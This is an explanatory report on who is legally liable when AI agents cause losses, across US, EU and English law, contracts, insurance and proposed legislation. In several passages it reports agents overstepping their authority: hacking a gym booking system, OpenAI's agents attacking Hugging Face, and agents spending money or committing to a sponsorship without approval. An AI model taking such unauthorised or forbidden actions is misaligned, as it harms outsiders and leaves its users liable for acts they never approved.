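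Penalties for failing to report work best when someone else is likely to discover the incident. Near misses are easy to hide, so protecting those who report them promptly is likely to bring in more information. The protection should cover the report and honest mistakes, but not deliberate misconduct or evidence that exists independently of the report, such as a firm's original logs. Otherwise a firm could shield itself from a claim by reporting first.

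## Who is liable under present law

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. An agent cannot own property, owe a duty or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal explained in August 2026, so liability has to fall on a person or a company. The cause of a loss does not by itself determine which one is liable. The Shapley method assigned most of the duplicate order's cost to the retailer, but a court would also consider what each firm had promised and how carefully it had acted.

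Solicitors Journal found no judgment that directly decides who pays when an AI agent causes a loss. The nearest decisions involve simpler software. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Otherwise, lawyers rely on general rules, a few new statutes and scholars' proposals, though the proposals are not binding unless a court or legislature adopts them.

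### What a claimant has to prove

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss | Standards of care are still forming, and purely financial losses rarely count |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |
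| Agency | The defendant authorised the act, appeared to authorise it, or knowingly accepted its benefits later | Agency law assumes that the agent is a person |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | An AI agent is not an employee |
| Contract | The defendant broke a binding agreement, which caused the loss | Outsiders to the agreement usually cannot sue |
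| Computer misuse | Someone gained access without permission, usually with knowledge or intent | The agent's user may have intended no such thing |
| Consumer law | A business acted unfairly or deceptively | It mainly protects consumers, and sometimes only a regulator can sue |

A claimant can sue almost anyone for negligence, but negligence is hard to prove. In California, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach was both the "actual" and the "proximate" cause of the injury, according to the Legislature's analysis of AB 316. Courts usually decide actual cause by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the breach. Proximate cause depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. English law has similar requirements.

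Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes two law professors on how American courts may apply these rules. Ryan Calo thinks judges are unlikely to make AI companies pay regardless of fault if they consider the technology socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release or monitoring. Anat Lior says that even if nobody can see inside a model, a court can infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. This inference is weaker when three companies' agents handled the same order, because the arrival of a second parcel does not show which of them failed.

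In negligence cases, American and English courts also generally refuse damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts make exceptions mostly where the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant or took responsibility for the claimant's interests. A firm that loses money through another firm's agent will therefore usually have a better claim in contract.

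In the United States, a product can be defective in its design, manufacture or warnings. Courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) describes the best-known ruling, in a mother's case against Character Technologies and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated Character Technologies' chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of an age check. She also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.

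Agency law determines when one person's act binds another. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains how US agency law might apply to software. A company gives actual authority through its instructions and settings. It creates apparent authority if its conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to act for it. It ratifies an unauthorised act if it knowingly accepts the benefits. But a true agency relationship also requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give, so courts would have to adapt the doctrine.

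In the much-cited American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, so the case does not establish that software can be a legal agent.

Computer-misuse law is hard to apply to agents because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The gym would have a much stronger case against him if he had asked for the hack. In the United States, a company suing under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must normally show intentional access without authorisation and at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

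The same difficulty would arise in a prosecution over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reported in October that lawyers and technology experts at a panel had warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from its agents' acts. Some offences, however, require only recklessness. A negligence claim would instead depend on how well OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents and how fast it had responded. By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. Such requests can precede a lawsuit. A Senate bill of October 2026 would widen liability for hacking by agents, but it was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) described it in November.

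Consumer law avoids some of these problems because it concerns the company's conduct. A firm may be deceiving its customers if it advertises that its agent always asks before spending money and the agent doesn't, whether or not anyone can explain the model. In the United States, only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the main federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but many state laws let customers sue.

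### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute removes only one defence. It does not create a new duty or make anyone liable regardless of fault, so the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

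If the duplicate order led to a lawsuit in California, AB 316 would bar the broker from arguing in its defense that its agent had decided on its own to drop the order number. The broker could still argue that the supplier's agent would have ignored the number anyway. AB 316 therefore does little to resolve the dispute between the broker and the supplier, because each can blame another company without mentioning its own agent's autonomy.

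### The EU's new product rules

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with a directive that entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). It covers products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). An agent on sale before then stays under the older rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it legally a new product. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its existing law.

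The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the EU rules, free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

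A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how the product may learn after release and how other products likely to be used with it may affect it. The manufacturer of an agent could therefore be liable if foreseeable interactions with other agents made the agent dangerous, even if it worked safely alone. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates.

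A manufacturer's liability for another company's defective component depends on control. If the manufacturer builds the component into its product, the injured person can claim against both companies. The same applies if the manufacturer authorises or consents to someone else connecting the component. Making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a connection does not count as consent.

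Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose documents and to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose what it must, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

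When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability). A company cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract or by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. It may escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states can restrict this defence.

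Observer describes a patient who receives the wrong drug after one agent assists with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a third checks it at the pharmacy. Each company might have a log that makes its own agent look blameless and does not record what passed between the agents. If the drug injured the patient, the directive would let the patient bring a claim against the manufacturer of any defective agent in the chain and would help the patient get those logs.

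The directive would not help the three firms in the marketplace. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used solely for business.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault depend on each country's law, and a business that sues another business gets none of the new directive's help with evidence.

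### How English law differs

The UK is outside the EU, so the new directive does not apply in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers physical harm, but its application to software is unclear. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, which discusses a draft of the statement described next.

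In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and other experts, published the final version of its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues conclude that existing law can handle most such cases, usually through contract or negligence. The statement does not bind judges, but it carries weight because so few cases have reached the courts.

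English law holds an employer liable for an employee's careless use of AI, but not for the AI itself as if it were an employee. Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that an organisation remains responsible for them even if someone else does the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* gives the statement's example of a hospital trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

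A non-delegable duty helps patients and employees more than trading partners, because it arises mainly where the law already gives someone special protection. So a retailer cannot assume that its supplier owes it such a duty to catch every duplicate order.

### Three difficulties when several agents are involved

Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that these rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer and user. In many newer systems, an agent chooses other companies' agents to work with as it runs, and no person selects the combination. She identifies three resulting problems, each of which existing law can partly address.

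Product law assumes that someone decides what goes into a product before selling it, but an orchestrator can choose other agents at run time. Srinivasan asks whether the orchestrator's developer has "assembled" a product from agents that it never specified. In the EU, the test of whether the developer consented to a component gives at least a starting point. A developer that lets its orchestrator choose from an approved list has probably consented to the agents on that list. If the orchestrator can call any agent it finds online, the developer may not have consented to any of them.

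The less careful developer need not escape liability this way. The claimant could argue that the orchestrator was defective because it delegated dangerous tasks to unknown agents. An American claimant could make a similar argument about its design. Neither argument requires a court to treat the whole changing group of agents as one product. No court has yet decided such a case, and the claimant would still need to show that a safer design was possible or that the public was entitled to expect one.

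Srinivasan argues that employer-type liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents recruit others across company boundaries. For human employees, the law does not require such specific authorisation. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who obstructed a rival bus, although the company had expressly forbidden it. An employer can be liable for an act it prohibited if the employee was doing the job, even if badly.

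That rule does not apply directly to software, but a company could still be liable for negligence, which depends on its own choices. It could be careless in letting its agent recruit unknown agents and pass them customers' data, even if it never knew which agents would be involved. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence, but under the statute's wording, every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question loses it. The statute leaves open how the companies should share the cost.

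If the interaction of several agents causes a loss, a claimant may be unable to show how much each agent contributed. Courts already have rules for some similar cases. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts can treat both as causes. California courts ask whether each act was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

English judges sometimes ask whether a wrong made a "material contribution" to the harm. In a 1956 case, a worker fell ill from breathing dust, only some of which was his employer's fault. He recovered damages because the wrongful dust had contributed materially to his illness. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's final statement expands on how this test might apply to AI.

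When several firms are liable for one indivisible loss, a court can often hold each liable for all of it. In England, a firm that pays can then recover a fair share from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. California lets victims of negligence collect all of their economic loss from any liable defendant, but limits each defendant's liability for losses such as pain and suffering to its share of the fault. Some other states limit economic damages in the same way, so a claimant there bears an insolvent firm's share of the loss.

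The duplicate order is a harder case than the two fires because both the broker and the supplier failed to do something that would have helped only if the other had acted properly. An Alabama court faced the same problem in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). A rental company had not repaired a car's brakes, but the driver may never have tried to apply them. The court reasoned that if the driver had not tried to brake, the faulty brakes did not cause the crash.

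By the same reasoning, the supplier's missing check might not count as a cause, because no order number arrived for it to check. The broker alone would then be liable. A court that followed the case of the two fires might instead hold both firms liable. Courts can therefore use old cases to avoid clearing everyone, but they may not all reach the same answer.

Srinivasan's strongest point is that the broker's dropped number is easy to prove if both messages survive and almost impossible to prove otherwise. Joint liability doesn't solve this, because the claimant must first prove that each defendant did something wrong and contributed to the loss. She proposes mandatory logs of every exchange between agents, which would help in applying both existing rules and any new ones.

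### Two accounts of how the law could treat agents

Scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI systems resemble traditional products closely enough for targeted reforms to suffice. He compares the uncertainty about their effects to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts already judge whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that chains of agents divide authority so finely that the law should focus on who delegated it, with responsibility allocated in advance.

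Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from the principal-agent relationship. Using American law, they distinguish two ways a principal can be liable for its own carelessness. Negligent selection means choosing an unsuitable agent, such as one with no safeguards for handling payments. Negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control the agent. If an agent recruits other agents, they think a claim for negligent supervision fits better, because the principal did not select the later agents.

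Gabison and Xian also consider vicarious liability, which makes a principal liable for its agent's wrong even if the principal was careful. It normally applies to employees and not to independent contractors, whose methods the principal does not control. They assume that principals have enough control over AI agents for it to apply. This is the weakest part of their account, since they acknowledge that language-model agents cannot consent to an agency relationship. Claims about selection and supervision avoid this problem because they concern what a person or company did.

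Liability can also depend on who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. A user often cannot inspect or change a model, which favours holding the developer liable, but the developer may not know what the user will do with it. Gabison and Xian conclude that the law should first make clear who is liable, and that developers and users can then divide the risk by contract.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, published in June, asks how far the agent departed from a plan that a person had approved. The framework distinguishes three types of interaction and links each to existing law:

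- Pure tool use: the person controls each step, so the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- Collaborative planning: the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Courts can borrow rules about contractors and professional advice.
- Autonomous drift: the agent changes course without checking with the person. Courts can compare this to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand, or apply strict product liability.

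In one of Yao's examples, a man asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people, but it never asked him to approve the spending. Yao would use the log to find where the agent departed from the approved plan. The developer would also have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes checking the user's limits, being open about uncertainty and keeping useful logs.

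This is a practical way to examine one agent's relationship with its user, and a single incident can move from one type to another. It is less helpful with the duplicate order, because the retailer's agent was still trying to complete the approved purchase. The important failures occurred in messages between companies, and no single user's log would contain them. Gabison and Xian's account is more useful there because it lets a court examine how each company chose and supervised its own agent. Both accounts are scholarly arguments, and a claimant must still prove duty, breach and causation.

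### The duplicate order, party by party

The dispute would probably begin with contract law, because all three firms trade on the marketplace and the loss is financial. A court would first have to decide whether the repeat created a second sale, which depends partly on whom the broker represented.

If the broker represented the retailer, the supplier could argue that it had received what looked like a new order from someone with authority to place it. The retailer might then have to pay for both shipments and claim the loss from the broker. If the broker represented the supplier, the law would usually treat the supplier as knowing what the broker knew. The retailer's message included the original order number, so the retailer could argue that it had never offered to buy a second batch. The supplier would then bear the loss first.

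The retailer might also argue that any second sale was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price after a system failure. To assess one side's mistake, the majority looked at what the other side's programmer had known when writing the program. Here, the supplier's agent had no order number that would have revealed the mistake. Solicitors Journal warns that the case may be a poor guide to language models because it involved software with predictable rules.

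The table applies these rules to each party. No court has decided a case on these facts, so the assessments are judgements about how the arguments would probably fare.

| Party | Best claim against it | Its best reply | Likely strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | It owes payment for a second order | It sent the original number and wanted one delivery | Depends on whom the broker represented |
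| Broker | It broke a promise to pass on orders accurately | The supplier would have ignored the number | Strong on breach, disputed on causation |
| Supplier | It agreed to check for repeats and did not | No number arrived for it to check | Strong only if it had agreed to make the check |
| Marketplace operator | It promised to enforce order numbers or block duplicates | It only provided a place to trade | Weak without such a promise |
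| Developers of the agents | They sold software that did not do what they had promised | The firm that deployed it changed or misused it | Possible for their own customers, weak for others |
| Developers of the underlying models | They carelessly released an unsuitable model | They could not foresee this use, and other software caused the fault | Weak |

The retailer can defend the resend as reasonable without relying on autonomy, unless the parties had agreed on a longer wait. Its position would be worse if it discovered the mistake and then sold the extra goods as its own, because this could count as ratifying the order. If an employee had carelessly approved the resend, the retailer could also be liable as the employer, but that approval would not excuse the broker.

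The broker seems the most exposed to liability, because its job was to pass on orders and its agent lost part of one. It would have a serious argument about causation, but a court could reject that argument by following the reasoning in either the Alabama case or the two-fires case. If the supplier sued, the broker could also argue that the supplier's own failure to check should reduce the damages.

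Whether the supplier breached a duty depends largely on what it had agreed to do. If the marketplace's terms required every seller to check order numbers, the supplier breached its duty by not checking them. Without such a term, the retailer would have to argue that a careful supplier would have checked, and that the supplier owed the retailer a duty to prevent financial loss.

The marketplace operator could see both orders, but being able to prevent a loss does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A claimant would look for a promise in the operator's terms or advertising. The EU's product directive can make an online platform liable when it appears to be the seller of a defective product, but that rule protects consumers, so it would not help these firms.

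The broker could sue the developer that supplied its agent if the developer had promised accurate forwarding in their contract. The retailer and the supplier have no such contract, and their losses are financial, so they would struggle to sue that developer in negligence. The company behind the underlying model is even further removed. A claimant suing it would need to show that the model, rather than the broker's instructions or software, dropped the number, and that the company should have guarded against this kind of loss.

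AB 316 would stop the model's developer from blaming the model's autonomy, but it would not create the missing duty or provide the missing proof. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK taskforce considers developers of general-purpose models unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability for agents' conduct, especially for model developers. In the duplicate-order case, the developer's position may be reasonable if the model worked as described and the broker could have copied the number with ordinary software. It would be harder to defend if the developer knew that the model often lost such details and sold it for processing orders without a warning.

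## Dividing liability by contract, insurance and new legislation

A court could decide the duplicate-order dispute in several ways, so the three firms have good reason to agree beforehand on who would pay. A contract can settle this, but it binds only the firms that sign it, and a promise to pay is worth little if the firm that made it runs out of money. Insurance can provide the money, although some policies now exclude AI. Members of the US Congress have proposed new rules on liability, but Dickinson Wright's review of 9 November 2026 found no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

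### What firms can agree in advance

Few firms seem to have done this yet. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports on a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023, in which terms specific to AI were rare. In the marketplace, five kinds of term would matter most:

- An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The broker could promise to reimburse the retailer and the supplier if its agent drops or changes part of an order.
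- A cap limits what a firm has to pay. If the broker's indemnity stops at $250,000 per order, the other $50,000 of the loss stays with whoever suffered it.
- A duty to keep and share records could require each firm to store its agents' messages for two years and hand them over within five days of a loss. If a firm cannot produce a message, the contract can let the others presume that it would have supported their case.
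- Marketplace rules can decide whether a repeat order creates a second sale. Dickinson Wright notes that under a law in force in nearly every US state, an agent's order can bind its principal even if no person reviewed it. The marketplace could provide that an identical order within an hour creates no new sale until the buyer confirms it.
- A dispute procedure can get money moving before anyone settles the legal arguments. An independent expert could read the logs and decide within 28 days who pays for now, subject to correction by a court. English construction law gives builders a similar procedure so that they don't run out of cash while they wait.

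A customer can also ask for a guaranteed standard of work. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) recommends measuring what the agent achieves, such as 99 per cent of invoices processed correctly, because a promise that the software will be available doesn't protect the customer from costly errors. But an agent that handles 100 orders a day could get one wrong every day and still meet a 99 per cent target. If the supplier misses the target, the customer usually gets a credit against fees, which would barely reduce a $300,000 loss. The broker would need a separate promise from its supplier about rare, expensive failures.

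### What AI providers' terms require of customers

Most providers make no such promise. According to Reworked, the major providers of AI to businesses disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate, exclude indirect losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the broker pays its provider $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000, or 8 per cent of the loss.

Some software contracts now make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Docker (2026), whose software lets companies run programs and agents in isolated environments, updated its subscription agreement in August. Under the agreement, when an agent acts autonomously, "as between the parties, Customer is solely responsible for such actions", even if nobody authorised or could have foreseen them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, include this sentence about agents for both business customers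 and consumers: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf."

Banks may also hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors. *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a post by the security company PromptArmor, quotes terms from Chase that do this even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

Providers have a reasonable argument for some of this. Docker's customers choose which files and network addresses an agent can reach, and Docker cannot know whether the agent is handling a $10 order or a $300,000 one. Docker also accepts responsibility for complying with AI laws that apply to its own AI features generally. But Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) points out that the supplier largely controls whether an agent stays within the permissions the customer sets, while the customer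 bears the legal consequences if the agent exceeds them.

OpenAI's terms also require customers to review their agents' actions. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail. Customers who accept these terms may therefore be promising a review they cannot carry out.

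### Why a contract does not bind an injured outsider

Docker's clause divides responsibility only "as between the parties", meaning Docker and its customer. If an agent that a customer runs on Docker's software damages a third party's server, the third party can still sue Docker, the customer or both, because it never accepted the agreement. For the same reason, the clause does not limit what the third party can recover.

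The stranger still has to prove a claim under the general law. If Docker had to pay, it could try to recover the money from its customer under their agreement, but if the customer was insolvent, Docker would be left with the cost.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI that Dickinson Wright describes rely on this kind of general law, and neither plaintiff needs to show that OpenAI broke a contract. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over how the company advertises ChatGPT.

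The marketplace can leave fewer parties outside the contract by making every firm accept the same rules before its agent can trade. Those rules would then bind the owners of all 200 agents, but not a delivery company or a member of the public whom an agent harmed.

### When one firm cannot pay

Suppose a court sets fault for the duplicate order at 20 per cent for the retailer and 40 per cent each for the broker and the supplier. The retailer's share of the $300,000 is $60,000, and the broker and the supplier owe $120,000 each. The broker is insolvent and pays nothing, so someone else has to bear its share.

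If each firm pays only its own share, the firm that first suffered the loss bears the gap. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that American legal experts drafted for the states in 1977, instead requires the solvent firms, including the one that brought the claim, to cover the gap in proportion to their fault. The retailer is 20 per cent at fault and the supplier 40 per cent, so under this rule the retailer would cover a third of the gap ($40,000) and the supplier two thirds ($80,000).

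| Rule | Who suffered the loss first | Retailer bears | Broker bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | Retailer | $180,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Each pays only its own share | Supplier | $60,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Solvent firms share the gap by fault | Either | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Under the first rule, the retailer could bear $60,000 or $180,000 for the same conduct, depending on whether it had already paid for the second shipment. Sharing the gap removes that dependence, but it makes the supplier pay $80,000 more than its own share if the retailer suffered the loss first. Some courts would go further and make the solvent defendant cover the whole gap, so the supplier would bear $240,000 if the retailer sued.

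An indemnity from the broker would not help, because the retailer and the supplier would become two more of its unpaid creditors. The marketplace could instead require every broker to deposit money or carry insurance. A policy that paid the broker's $120,000 would leave the retailer with $60,000 and the supplier with $120,000 under any of these rules.

### What insurers will cover

The broker would have to check that its policy covers AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work. Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions,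 so two firms with otherwise similar policies could have different cover.

These forms are for general liability insurance, which would probably not pay for the duplicate order even without them, because the loss is purely financial. The broker would more likely need cover for professional errors, where AI exclusions have also appeared. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. A firm should ask in writing whether its policy covers an agent's unauthorised purchase, and whether it still applies if another company's agent contributed to the loss.

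Correlated failure is especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $300,000. It expects ten losses a year, or $3 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 21 in a year is less than 0.1 per cent, so about $6.3 million would almost always cover a year's losses.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model and fail together in one year out of 100. The average loss is still $3 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $300 million in the year they fail. Premiums of $3,000 per firm would take a century to raise that much. Signing up more firms that use the model increases the loss in that year, whereas adding customers with independent risks makes losses more predictable.

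Insurers cover hurricanes, which damage many properties at once, by spreading the risk across regions and using decades of records to set prices. These methods would work less well for AI models. A fault in a widely used model could affect every region on the same day, and developers replace models within months, so past claims are less useful for estimating the next model's risk. An insurer could limit its total exposure to each model, but it would need to know which models every customer and its main trading partners use.

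### Strict liability or reasonable care

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it causes even if they were careful, while under a reasonable-care rule they pay only if they were careless. Suppose the broker can spend $1,000 a year on a check that cuts the annual chance of a $300,000 loss from 2 to 1 per cent. The check prevents an average of $3,000 in losses a year, so a court would probably call the broker careless for omitting it. Either rule therefore gives the broker a reason to pay for the check.

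Under strict liability, the broker bears the remaining 1 per cent risk, at an expected cost of $3,000 a year, whereas under a reasonable-care rule the victim bears it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability therefore also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. A broker that pays for every accident has a reason to use fewer agents, or to take precautions even when a court would never notice their absence.

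Neither rule works well on a firm with few assets. If the broker owns only $50,000, that is the most it can lose, so the check is worth $500 a year to it (1 per cent of $50,000). It will skip the $1,000 check and take the risk. Small losses also weaken the incentive to check, because few people sue over them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that reportedly spent someone's money without permission. The same fault might have allowed much larger losses.

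Supporters of liability want developers to act before such losses happen. Axios describes it as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. The case for strict liability is strongest for large developers, who can pay and who know most about their models, while victims would struggle to prove carelessness inside a company's testing programme. But strict liability could discourage useful products and make one firm pay for failures that others could have prevented more cheaply. In the marketplace, the supplier's agent could have compared order numbers at almost no cost. A strict rule would need to reduce the supplier's compensation for its own carelessness, so the parties would still have to argue about fault to a large extent.

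The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in late September 2025, mixes the two approaches. It would treat AI systems as products. According to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, developers could face claims for defective design and missing warnings as well as strict liability. A deployer that misused or modified the system could also be liable, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could restrict contract terms like the caps described above.

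Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The bill would also burden small firms unevenly. A small firm that buys its agent from a large developer could often get out of a lawsuit, but one that uses an open-weight model from an unknown or bankrupt developer could not. That might push small deployers towards the biggest providers, even where an open model would be just as safe.

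Open-weight models are difficult under either rule. Their developers cannot withdraw a copy or see what its users do, and may earn nothing from it. Strict liability for every later use could stop them from publishing. Under a reasonable-care rule, a court could at least ask whether the developer tested for obvious dangers before release. However, as Keith reports from the October panel, liability becomes harder to establish once several parties have modified an open model. Someone who removes its safeguards is often better able to prevent the harm than the original developer, but may be unable to pay damages.

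### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, in three ways:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss through hacking.
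- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could sue to stop offences by operators or developers.

The rule for developers requires a form of reasonable care. It addresses the main weakness of present hacking law, which usually requires someone to have intended the intrusion. OpenAI had trained and tested its models for hacking before they attacked Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could easily prove that the company knew they could hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

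The rule for operators is less clear. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent acts recklessly, but recklessness normally means a person knew of a risk and ignored it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's article from before the announcement, in which users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because a court can examine what the user knew and what limits they set.

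Large developers would have the strongest reason to take more care, since they can pay damages and their executives could face prosecution. A small deployer would need to limit its agent's access to what it can supervise. The rule could be hard on an open-weight developer, because almost any capable coding model can also hack and users can remove its safeguards. The developer's liability would depend largely on whether courts judged those safeguards at release or after someone had altered them. The bill would not cover the duplicate order, which involved no hacking.

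Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. Unlike Hawley, the White House and many Republicans prefer voluntary commitments. At the September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being "morally bound" by such commitments, according to Krishnan. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released a separate draft on 7 October that would make it easier to sue AI developers. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

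### Mandatory insurance with a public backstop

The October panel also discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. Each plant must carry private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to the insurance and the pool combined, and Congress decides how to pay for anything beyond that.

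A similar scheme for AI would ensure that some money was available after a disaster. Insurers could refuse cover to a developer that had not isolated its tests, and developers that shared a pool would have a reason to watch one another. The pool would also address the broker's problem above, because a firm that must buy insurance cannot ignore losses larger than its own assets, at least if its premium reflects how careful it is.

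But the cap protects the industry from the largest losses, which it most needs to prevent. If a developer's share stops at $1 billion, it saves nothing by taking an extra precaution that would only reduce a $50 billion loss to $40 billion. The public would in effect subsidise that risk. Nuclear insurers also deal with fewer than 100 reactors, which are at known sites and have designs that change slowly. Nobody has a comparable list of AI agents, and insurers have little data to set premiums for them.

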